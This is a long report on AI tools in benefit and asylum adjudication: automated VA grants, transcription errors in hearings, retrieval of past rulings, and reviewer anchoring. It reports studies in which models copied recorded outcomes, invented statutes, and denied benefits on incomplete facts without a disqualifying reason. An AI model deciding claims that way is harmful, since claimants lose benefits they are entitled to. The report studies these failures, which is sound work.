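Other evidence of errors was anecdotal. Representative Maxine Dexter said that veterans' advocates in her district had the impression that mistakes were becoming more common. She also submitted a claim document that she said cited Google on a veteran's employability and then quoted what appeared to be AI-generated text. If she was right, generated text had entered the reasoning of a claim even though VA describes its main tool as one for gathering evidence. Representative Nikki Budzinski said in July that some VA employees had received incorrect information from claims technology (Robles, 2026,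 *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

VA's evidence that the tool saves time is also incomplete. Devlin said the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025. But in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz attributed a 61 percent fall in the backlog to workload management and overtime.

VA also uses machine learning to fill in parts of draft memos about veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals. The PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded benefits for these veterans, greatly increased demand for the memos. Kasperowicz said that completing one by hand could take 30 to 60 minutes. An error in a memo could lead the processor to the wrong conclusion about exposure, even though the memo itself is not a ruling.

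VA's plans go further. It has been developing a tool to summarize the documents relevant to a veteran's claimed condition, and its AI strategy anticipates that AI will help with "preliminary adjudication," which could mean giving the processor a recommended outcome as well as evidence. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned a House subcommittee about such uses. He said that the opacity of generative AI could make errors harder for users to detect, and that uncertainty over who is accountable could complicate veterans' appeals.

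### Complete decisions from fixed rules

VA already issues some decisions that no employee has written or read. When a veteran dies of a condition connected to military service, eligible relatives can receive monthly payments. Since 2020, software has processed these claims by extracting data from the application and the death certificate and applying fixed rules to it. If the claim meets every rule, the system writes the decision, authorizes payment and produces the letter. If the system cannot grant the claim, it passes the file to an employee, so it never issues a denial.

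The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 through August 2024. Reviewers checked two samples of 80 claims and found that the evidence usually supported the award, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

Many of the defects were omissions. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the system might have considered other documents. At least 7,000 of the notices left out findings in the survivor's favor, which the law requires VA to include. These findings matter even to a survivor whose claim was granted, because they generally bind VA if it reviews the claim again.

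At least 190 grants also led to improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. WHQR (2026) described one case in which the system paid a family more than $22,000 after attributing a veteran's death to a service-connected condition without checking for the required medical evidence. In an earlier review of automated burial and related benefits, the inspector general estimated that 83 percent of 12,500 claims contained an error, according to MeriTalk.

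An analyst reported the missing evidence to VA in April 2020, the month before the department began to phase in the system, and staff closed the report that month without fixing the problem. Later quality reviews did not catch it because their checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the system had worked as intended and reached the right result. It did not cover the full contents of the letter. Nevada's 90 percent standard could have the same weakness.

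VA accepted the recommendation to revise the checklist, and VA OIG marked it as implemented in July 2026. VA disputed parts of OIG's approach but not the errors in the sample, which VA's own quality staff had confirmed.

VA OIG also criticized what VA told Congress. The PACT Act required VA to explain how it would avoid end-to-end automation and keep claims processors involved in decisions, but the review found that VA's plan did not mention that some grants involved no human.

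These results do not transfer directly to language models. A faulty rule produces the same mistake in every claim it applies to, which makes the mistake easier to trace. A language model may omit a document from one ruling and include a similar one in the next. VA's system cannot recognize when a claim needs a fuller explanation. A language model could write one, but the fuller explanation might make a reader less likely to suspect that something is missing.

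### Checking a draft or writing one

A human signs the decision under both Insight and Nevada's tool, but the software comes in at different stages. Insight raises its alerts after a Social Security judge has told the writer what the decision should be, whereas a Nevada referee will see the tool's findings before writing any of their own.

If Insight misses an error, the decision is no worse than it would have been without the software, unless staff rely on the alerts and check less carefully. A drafting tool, by contrast, can introduce an error that the referee would not have made, and the error stays in the ruling if the referee misses it. False alarms from Insight mostly waste time, though one could lead a writer to change something that was correct.

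Reviewers have a harder task when AI writes the first draft. An Insight alert identifies a specific issue, whereas a referee with an AI draft has to look for every kind of error, including missing evidence. The adjudicators in Colorado improved the model's drafts, but they were editing a handful of questions, which they could check against a short claim file without replaying a hearing.

Drafting tools appeal to agencies with backlogs because they are meant to do the writing, which a checker like Insight leaves to staff. A language model could also check rulings. In the absence case, the referee could write the ruling and then have a model compare it with the record. If the referee had forgotten the phone log, the model could flag the omission.

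## Transcription and summary errors in the record

Comparing a ruling with the record reveals an error only if the record is accurate. Nevada's tool drafts from a software-generated transcript, so a wrong word in the transcript can appear in the ruling even if the drafting model makes no mistakes.

### How one wrong word reaches the ruling

In the absence case, suppose the worker testifies, "I did call before both shifts," and the software writes, "I didn't call before both shifts." *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of mistake, in which a speaker said "I did look at that" and the transcript read "I didn't look at that."

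The referee next asks who answered, and the claimant names her supervisor, Denise. Someone who reads the whole transcript might notice that the two answers conflict. But a model summarizing it briefly may leave out the second answer and write that the claimant admitted she did not call. The AI draft then contains a finding that she gave no notice. Because the draft omits the conflict, it looks like an easy case in which the claimant lost on her own testimony.

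Other kinds of error can do similar damage:

| Error | At the hearing | In the transcript or summary | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Worker: "I did call" | Worker: "I didn't call" | She appears to concede the point |
| Invented text | The worker pauses while a television plays | Worker: "I forgot to call" | The record contains testimony nobody gave |
| Omission | Worker: "I called, and Denise answered" | Worker: "I called" | A detail that supports her account is missing |
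| Wrong speaker | Employer: "There was no call" | Worker: "There was no call" | An allegation becomes an admission |
| Lost qualification | Employer: "Nobody called, as far as I know" | The employer testified that nobody called | A guess becomes firm testimony |

Summaries are at particular risk of losing qualifiers such as "as far as I know", because a summary has to leave words out and these phrases can look unnecessary.

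### What word error rate counts

Developers usually report the accuracy of speech software as a word error rate. To compute it, someone first prepares a correct reference transcript. A program then lines up the two texts and counts the words the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). It divides the total by the number of words in the reference, N:

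WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a transcript changes "did" to "didn't" in the six-word sentence "I did call before both shifts," the error rate for that sentence is about 17 percent. If that were the only mistake in a 6,000-word hearing, the error rate for the whole hearing would be less than 0.02 percent. Software that dropped 300 repeated words from the same hearing would have a 5 percent error rate but would probably do much less harm.

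The best current transcription systems have an average word error rate of about 4.4 percent on a public leaderboard that Harrington and colleagues checked in November 2026. On spontaneous speech, which is closer to testimony, the top system's rate is between 5 and 12 percent. Even at 5 percent, the transcript of a 6,000-word hearing would contain about 300 errors, and a reader could not tell from the rate whether any of them mattered.

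Harrington and colleagues examined every error that a variant of OpenAI's Whisper made in transcribing about 65 minutes of conversation. The speakers were 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents. They wore individual microphones in a quiet room, and the researchers gave the software one voice at a time, which is easier to transcribe than a hearing with several people on the line. The software made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10 percent of the text.

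Substitutions made up 59 percent of the errors, and most of them changed the meaning. Many produced obvious nonsense that a reader could notice, but just over a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original words. These errors occurred about three times per minute of speech, though many would not matter to a legal decision.

Omissions were harder to see. In one place the software skipped 11 seconds of speech, about 50 words. It supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. A careful human transcriber would have written "inaudible." Invented text was rare in this test. The closest example was a 15-word remark that appeared twice.

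Two medical studies tested whether word error rate predicts harm. In one, *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 patient statements with faulty transcripts and rated whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most errors would not have, and word error rate predicted poorly which ones would. The clinicians initially agreed on only 79 percent of the ratings, so judging which errors matter is partly subjective.

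In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how transcription errors affect notes written from a transcript, a process much like drafting a ruling from one. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and had a language model write notes from the resulting transcripts. They kept the model and its instructions the same, so differences in the notes came from the noise. Mild noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54 to 17.25 percent, but the share of notes that an AI grader judged unsafe rose from 13.6 to about 27 percent.

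This can happen through small changes in wording. In one transcript "two hours" of pain became "two days," and in another a patient's "I don't see" a rash lost its "don't." Background voices were worse than steady noise, and in one case the transcript recorded a patient as taking a diabetes drug that the patient had not mentioned. A claimant who joins a hearing by phone from a busy household faces a similar risk. The speech model dates from 2023, and newer software may make fewer errors. Still, the test shows why a small change in the error rate is weak evidence that a transcript is safe to use.

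### Whose words the software gets wrong

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard US or British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank by a statistically significant amount over the period in only two sets.

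Those figures describe the worst-served accents, mostly in people reading aloud, and are too high for a typical accented speaker. Newer software can also be worse for some people. On one dataset, Meta's 2023 model had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for speakers whose accent came from Nkore, a Ugandan language. An agency that changes its transcription software therefore needs to test again on a range of accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice AI company Hume AI, found that realistic conditions, including emotion and noise, exposed failures that tests on clean speech missed.

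Speech disorders raise error rates further. Dysarthria, a weakness or loss of control in the speech muscles, can follow a stroke or accompany Parkinson's disease. Earlier studies cited in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) often found error rates above 30 percent for moderate dysarthria and above 60 percent for severe cases. For people who stutter, *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) found that repeated word fragments caused the most errors and drawn-out sounds the fewest.

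Transcription errors are a serious problem for disability hearings, where the condition that makes a claimant hard to transcribe may also be the reason for the claim. At a 30 percent error rate, the transcript of a claimant's account of daily life could be nearly useless as evidence, while an expert witness's testimony in the same hearing might be transcribed almost perfectly. A summary of both would probably give more space to the expert.

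### Social Security's automatic transcripts

The US Social Security Administration now uses software to record and transcribe its disability hearings. In December 2023, before the change, the agency told staff that its hearings office no longer provided written transcripts and that claimants could request the audio (Social Security Administration, 2023). At the time, a contractor called a verbatim hearing reporter kept log notes during the hearing.

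The replacement, Hearing Recordings and Transcriptions (HeaRT), records hearings in Microsoft Teams and generates a transcript automatically, according to the Social Security Administration's *Implementation of Hearing Recordings and Transcriptions (HeaRT)*, a July 2024 bulletin to staff. It also replaces the reporter's log notes. Those notes were much less detailed than a transcript, but a person wrote them while listening, so they gave an adjudicator an independent record to compare with the software's transcript.

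The Social Security Administration (2025) told claimants' representatives that it had finished rolling out the system on March 17, 2025, and had already used it in more than 100,000 hearings. In *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025), the agency credited generative AI with making the transcripts more accurate and expected to save about $5 million a year. The agency had previously relied on recordings and log notes, so it is unclear what it was comparing the new transcripts with.

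HeaRT produces the text that a drafting tool like Nevada's would need, though it does not write rulings. Representatives can download the audio through the agency's online service to check a disputed passage. Claimants without a representative cannot use that service and need another way to get the recording.

### Summaries of asylum interviews and social work visits

The UK Home Office has tested AI summaries on asylum decisions, which are at least as serious as benefit appeals. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. The first had 60 decision-makers using the tool and 15 working without it, and the second had 45 with the tool and 15 without. Participants logged the time they spent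 on each of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per case with a summary and 72 without. A separate tool for finding country policy information saved 37 minutes per case in its own pilot. All the times were self-reported, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available rather than typical.

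Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. In a sample of decisions, the evaluation found similar quality with and without the tool. That result applies only to summaries that specialists had checked, and it doesn't show what decision-makers would have done with the 9 percent that were removed. The 23-minute figure also leaves out the staff time spent checking summaries.

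The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. In a survey after the first pilot, 77 percent of the 26 respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Twenty-three percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

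The tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In the written answer, *Asylum*, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), pointed to general quality checks and said feedback arrangements for the tool were being set out. Norris did not mention specialists checking each summary, as they had in the pilot, but did say decision-makers must read all the evidence. If they do, a faulty summary should do less harm, but much of the time saved may depend on their reading the transcript less closely.

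British social workers use similar tools to turn conversations into case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. The social workers were enthusiastic about the time saved, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, but the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch." The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers took full responsibility for the notes but differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) warned of serious consequences if staff do not review the output properly. The interviews cannot establish how often the notes are wrong.

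### Why these errors last

An adjudicator who reads only a summary can question a false statement in it but cannot see what it left out. Similarly, someone reading a Nevada draft cannot tell from it whether a document was missed.

Reviewers can miss transcript errors even when they read along with the audio. Earlier research on forensic recordings found that seeing a transcript changed what listeners thought they heard. Harrington and colleagues had the same problem despite their training in phonetics, missing several errors in their first rounds of correction and needing multiple drafts. In a pilot study by Harrington and another researcher, fewer than half the participants corrected wrong pronouns and place names. In a benefits case, a wrong pronoun could misidentify who made a phone call.

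The appeal system can then preserve the error. In *Bundley*, the Board of Review believed the worker although the referee had not. A Board that read "I didn't call" in the transcript would have little reason to believe the worker. A court would have even less reason, because it defers to findings that substantial evidence supports. Federal courts apply the same standard to Social Security's findings.

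A court can reject an admission that the drafting model invented, because nothing in the record supports it. But if the transcription software invented the admission, the transcript appears to be evidence for it. The concern about deference that Elizabeth Carmona raised in Gizmodo is strongest here. The recording could prove the transcript wrong, but only if someone listens to it before the state deletes it, which Nevada law allows after six months.

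### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most direct safeguard is to link each statement in a summary to the transcript, and each line of the transcript to the recording. A referee who doubts "the claimant admitted she did not call" could play her answer in a few seconds. The complaints from Home Office users suggest that adjudicators would use such links, though none of these studies tested whether links help reviewers catch more errors. The links depend on accurate time markers, and Harrington and colleagues found several that were wrong. For testimony that decides the case, the referee could listen to the recording and write down what the witness said before looking at the transcript.

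Software can check quotations. Jiang and colleagues had their model quote the transcript to support important statements, and a second step removed anything without support. A simple program then discarded any quotation that did not match the transcript exactly. These steps reduced the share of unsafe notes from about 92 to 71 percent in heavy background speech, and from 40 to 33 percent in heavy steady noise. The method cannot fix an error in the transcript itself, so a mistranscribed "I didn't call" would pass the check because it matches the transcript.

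A claimant can catch that error because she knows what she said. An agency could send her the transcript and audio before the referee rules and let her request corrections. This would work best for errors in names, places and dates, which outside reviewers often miss. She might also try to use corrections to improve her testimony, so the recording would have to settle any dispute. Some people whose speech is transcribed worst by software, such as those who speak English as a second language, may also struggle to check a long English transcript and would need an interpreter or other help. These studies offer no evidence on how many errors claimants would find.

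Agencies can also test the software on their own hearings before relying on it. A useful test would count errors in negations, names, dates and speakers separately, and compare results across accents and speech disorders. Ellis and colleagues found that a language model could help with the grading. On 50 test cases, it matched the clinicians' final ratings 90 percent of the time, compared with 94 and 80 percent for the two clinicians individually. But the model needed a correct transcript to compare against, so people would still have to prepare one for each test hearing.

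Errors can enter the evidence before a hearing begins, for example when a doctor uses AI to write a note that later supports a disability claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA staff used general chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarize care, but VA had no way to label or trace the results, so it could not readily find or investigate patterns of error. An adjudicator who reads such a note cannot tell that a model wrote it, and so has no particular reason to ask the claimant whether it is right.

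## What a drafting model takes from past rulings

Past rulings, like the hearing record, can shape an AI draft, and they can reach the model in three ways. An agency can train the model on old rulings (fine-tuning). A search program can retrieve similar rulings and add them to the model's input, as Nevada plans. Once referees sign AI drafts, those drafts can also enter the database as past rulings.

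### Fine-tuning on old rulings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For appeals, an agency would pair each old hearing record with the ruling the referee signed. The model predicts the ruling piece by piece, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text more likely. After thousands of pairs, the model writes like the agency's referees. It may also decide like them, because training moves its output toward the signed ruling whether or not that ruling was right. If referees have tended to disbelieve workers who lack phone records, the model can reproduce that tendency even if no one wrote it down as a rule.

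It is unclear whether Nevada uses this method. Stanfield told Gizmodo that the model would go through a period of fine-tuning, but he may have meant only general adjustments.

Models can share the inconsistencies of human decision-makers. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with physicians and psychologists on disability certification. For both the models and the humans, the decision to grant benefits had no statistically significant relationship to how well the same assessor thought the person functioned. This similarity alone does not show where the models' inconsistency came from.

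### How retrieval carries a base rate

Retrieval adds past rulings to the model's input without changing the model. Suppose the search in the absence case returns ten earlier rulings on missed shifts, seven of them denials. Those seven contain a finding such as "the claimant failed to give notice," followed by a conclusion of misconduct. Because the model predicts its text from its input, that wording becomes more likely to appear in the draft. The base rate, the share of similar cases that ended in denial, then counts against the worker, although it has no bearing on whether she phoned.

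Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured how much past outcomes sway a model's decisions on refund, warranty and claim requests. They chose 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and gave it each request with the written policy and three nearly identical past cases. When they changed only the recorded outcomes of those cases from denial to approval, DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked denied, and in all six tries when the same cases were marked approved.

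Instructions only partly reduced the effect. In a separate run, it was 39.0 points without an instruction, 29.1 points when the researchers told DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions, and 21.8 points when they warned it that the database might contain errors.

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. The two largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. With the outcomes removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. The comparison may have revealed what a request lacked, or it may have led the models to apply an unfairly high standard. In the absence case, a worker with no phone log might look worse beside workers who won with one.

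Past cases could also lower a model's agreement with human reviewers even when their outcomes were right. When a keyword search supplied such cases, agreement was 19.7 points lower for Opus and 15.4 points lower for Sol than with no past cases.

Real databases probably hold few near-copies of a new appeal, and stored outcomes influenced decisions much less without them. But when Yao and colleagues removed each request's near-copies from the database, reversing every stored outcome still moved DeepSeek's decisions by 15.6 points.

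A mix of denials and awards among the example rulings may not shift a draft in proportion. In *BiasICL* (2025), a study of medical images, models' predictions changed almost linearly with the share of positive examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a lopsided effect in a small model that graded answers to questions about videos. On one dataset, where human reviewers accepted 56.5 percent of answers, the model accepted 86 percent when three of its four examples were acceptances and 58 percent when three were rejections. A set of seven denials and three awards might therefore affect a draft strongly or very little, and an agency would have to measure the effect on its own tool. None of these experiments used a full ruling, where copied phrasing could increase the effect.

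### When signed drafts return to the database

The third route begins when a referee signs a draft that contains a mistake. Suppose the tool drafts a denial because a worker has no phone log, although the employer carries the burden of proof. The referee misses the mistake and signs, and the ruling enters the database. Months later, a search retrieves it for another worker's appeal, and the model repeats the reasoning. If the referee in that appeal also signs, the database will hold two rulings with the same mistake.

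*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases in which a model's training or test data depend on decisions that its earlier predictions influenced. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation calls its plan to refine the tool from referees' decisions a "virtuous cycle." That works if referees correct the errors in the drafts, but any errors they miss go back into the tool as part of signed decisions.

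*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated such loops with general web questions. The researchers had a model answer a question from a set of web pages and expand an answer into an article, which became a source for the next round. In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. One article written by the model could start this collapse, because the model cited its own writing more than the writing's quality warranted. Repeated runs of the same question settled on different answers, so the surviving answer depended partly on chance.

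Ordinary accuracy checks can miss a shift toward AI-written sources. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that when AI had written half of the available documents, those documents filled 68 to 76 percent of the top ten search results, yet the accuracy of the final answers barely changed.

An appeals database differs from the web because referees edit the drafts and every appeal has its own facts. But AI-drafted rulings could accumulate quickly. If a state with 10,000 old rulings added 1,000 AI-drafted ones a month, half the database would be AI-drafted after ten months.

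### Why past rulings are a skewed sample

Even a database with no AI drafts is an unreliable guide to who deserves benefits, because some denials mainly reflect a missed hearing. Connecticut's guidance, *Do I have to attend the appeal hearing?*, states that claimants will probably lose if they do not attend and that a job interview is not an acceptable excuse. If the worker in the absence case had missed her hearing, the referee would have heard only the employer's side. The ruling might then read as though she had no answer to the charge, and a model could treat it as a typical denial.

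Other losing claimants had nobody to represent them. The Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2017) found that in Social Security disability hearings from fiscal years 2007 to 2015, claimants with a representative, such as a lawyer or relative, won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives may choose stronger cases, which could explain part of the gap. Still, some unrepresented claimants may have been denied because they did not know to submit certain evidence.

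The outcome also depended on the judge. After accounting for measurable differences between claimants and hearing offices, GAO estimated that the chance of an award on a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the generous end of the range and one near the strict end. The spread narrowed by 5 points over the period, which officials credited to quality checks and training. In a database of such rulings, the judges who decide the most cases have the most influence, regardless of how well they decide them. As of January 2026, Social Security still published no measure of how accurate or consistent its judges' decisions were.

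The rules that past rulings apply also change. Glaze and colleagues report that Social Security's appeals staff made hundreds of changes to the agency's procedural guidance. Some of Nevada's past rulings probably applied temporary pandemic rules. A search could return one of those rulings for an ordinary claim today, and its reasoning would look sound even though the rule has expired.

### A perfect score for copying mistakes

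Errors in past rulings also distort any test that uses those rulings as the answer key. Suppose an agency tests its tool on 1,000 past appeals, and referees decided 100 of them wrongly. A model that copies every ruling scores 100 percent, while a model that decides every case correctly scores 90 percent because it disagrees with the 100 mistaken rulings.

| Model | Matches among the 900 correct rulings | Matches among the 100 wrong rulings | Score | True accuracy |
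|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every ruling | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Decides every case correctly | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies every mistake and adds 100 of its own | 800 | 100 | 90% | 80% |

Either a perfect model or one that is wrong 200 times could therefore score 90 percent. Either could also meet Nevada's 90 percent standard if the department compares drafts with the original rulings. Adjusting a perfect model to raise its score would train it to repeat the referees' mistakes.

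### The case for consistency

A serious argument for drawing on past rulings is that people in the same situation should get the same result. A 46-point gap means that a claimant's income can depend on which judge hears the case. If every adjudicator started from a draft by the same tool, their rulings might differ less. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that systems trained on past determinations could detect inconsistent decisions in similar cases. It adds that an agency could evaluate and correct one central system more rigorously than a large staff.

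Two experiments support part of this argument. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident, which 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. In *Judge AI* (2026), they tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. GPT-4o followed precedent, and its decision was not affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had influenced the judges.

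Posner and Saran acknowledge that a departure from the formal rule is not always an error, because some legal standards leave room for discretion. Both experiments also gave the models settled facts, so the models never had to resolve a factual dispute, such as whether someone had made a phone call. They worked from legal authorities and the parties' arguments, with no database of routine outcomes to imitate. The results are therefore better evidence for a tool that applies the law uniformly than for one that follows past rulings.

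A single model can also treat identical cases differently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two versions of the same consumer complaint, written in different styles, led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. That looks small beside the gap between judges, though the two figures measure different things. Consistent errors are a larger worry, because a harsh tool could affect every claimant rather than only those assigned to one harsh judge. Nevada's award entry reports "significantly improved" consistency but gives no figures, and even high consistency would not show that the rulings were right.

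### Choosing cases and testing for copying

An agency could let the search return only rulings that a higher body has upheld. This would exclude reversed rulings, but also every ruling that nobody appealed. An upheld ruling may also be a poor example. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Appeals Commission upheld the dismissal of one appeal because the claimant had missed a telephone hearing, a reason unrelated to the merits of the claim. Glaze and colleagues point out that the rate at which reviewers send cases back is an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers differ. A better filter would keep rulings in which the reviewer considered the merits under current law. It could also exclude AI-drafted rulings to interrupt the feedback loop.

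Even accurate past cases misled the largest models on close calls, but retrieving only statutes and official guidance would not by itself prevent wrongful denials. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 test questions from the state's unemployment law and training materials. In 56 percent of the questions, they withheld facts an adjudicator would need, so the right answer was to ask for more information. Four AI systems with access to the law and guidance gave that answer only 15 percent of the time on average. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

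The researchers then built a system that lists the required facts and checks for each one before deciding. It answered 89 percent of both the complete and the incomplete cases correctly. Newer models may need less help, but the test remains useful because its answer key comes from the rules, so a model cannot score well by repeating adjudicators' past decisions.

The agency can test whether a draft follows the evidence by running the tool on two versions of a hearing record that differ in a single detail. If that detail is whether the worker phoned, the finding about notice should change. If it is only her way of speaking, the outcome should stay the same. The agency can also keep the record fixed and reverse the outcomes of the retrieved rulings, as Yao and colleagues did. If the draft's outcome then changes more often than it does between repeated runs with nothing changed, the tool is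 following the old outcomes. The agency would need to repeat the test whenever it changes models, because the effects varied even among models from the same company.

To find out which past rulings were wrong, an agency needs experts who decide each case from the record without seeing the old outcome or the AI draft. The U.S. Department of Labor's existing criteria for grading appeal hearings and decisions could be a starting point. Each appeal would need several graders, because experts can reasonably differ on close cases. An agency that uses a language model as the grader would still need to hide the old outcome, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influence model graders too.

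Blind grading is expensive, but it would identify the 100 mistaken rulings in the earlier example. Those are the only cases where a model that copies past rulings would give a different answer from one that decides correctly.

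## How a draft's conclusion influences the person editing it

A wrong draft harms a claimant only if the referee signs it without correcting the error. Suppose the AI draft in the absence case denies benefits because the worker gave no notice, and leaves out her testimony that she spoke to her supervisor, Denise. A referee who would have believed the worker without the draft might then sign the denial.

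### How the error survives editing

Anchoring can begin when the referee first reads the draft. Suppose that, without the draft, the referee would estimate a 45 percent chance that the worker failed to call. The employer has the burden of proof, so the worker would win. If reading the draft first raises that estimate to 55 percent, the worker would lose.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a shift of about this size. In the study, 260 lay people judged nine criminal cases, each with five witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system also assessed each defendant, wrongly in three of the cases. When the testimony pointed to innocence, participants put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average if they judged before seeing the wrong assessment, and at 28 if they saw it first.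 When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. A shift of about ten points would rarely reverse a verdict in such clear cases, but it could in a dispute as close as the one about the phone call. Legal training is unlikely to remove the effect, since *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites evidence of anchoring from research on jurors and professional judges.

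Automation bias is more likely once the referee has seen many good drafts and assumes this one is good too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, counts new errors that appear with AI support as automation bias and a shift in estimates towards the AI's figure as anchoring.

A referee who does check the draft may look mainly for evidence that supports it. She might take a pause in the worker's testimony about the calls as evasion, when without the draft she might have assumed that the worker was trying to remember. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, in one of which participants read long answers written by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The time a referee spends checking a draft is therefore weak evidence that the check was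 effective.

Official prose can also make a weak finding look considered. A draft that calls the worker's account "vague and uncorroborated" reads like the judgment of someone who listened to her. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when language models attempted a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, their written judgments at first looked legally valid even to the exam jury, although they cited nonexistent statutes and applied real ones to irrelevant points. The style's own contribution is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent prose increases automation bias, though the idea is plausible.

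Disagreeing with the draft takes more work than signing it. If the draft denies benefits, a referee who wants to rule for the worker has to write new findings, explain why the worker was credible and change the conclusion. In Nevada, the change would also lead to an internal investigation and give the employer an appeal that the Board of Review could not decline, so a denial is less likely to face review. Participants in most experiments on AI advice have no supervisor, backlog or reviewing board, so the results may understate the pressure to accept a draft.

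The missing testimony about Denise may be the hardest error to notice because finding an omission means redoing the work the tool was meant to save, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

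Even errors that are easy to check can get past the person who signs. ABA Journal reported that two US federal judges withdrew rulings, one that referred to nonexistent allegations and another that contained fake quotations.

### Caseworkers with deliberately wrong suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefit adjudication. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food assistance program, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

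Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, scored 57 percent. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, scored 76 percent. Even the least accurate chatbots raised the average because the questions were hard and the chatbots were usually more accurate than the caseworkers.

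Individual wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy substantially. Gosciak and colleagues separately analyzed 35 questions that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. Accuracy on these was 38 percent with no suggestion, 73 percent with a correct one and about 19 percent with a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75 to 30 percent, so many caseworkers apparently missed questions they would have got right alone. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

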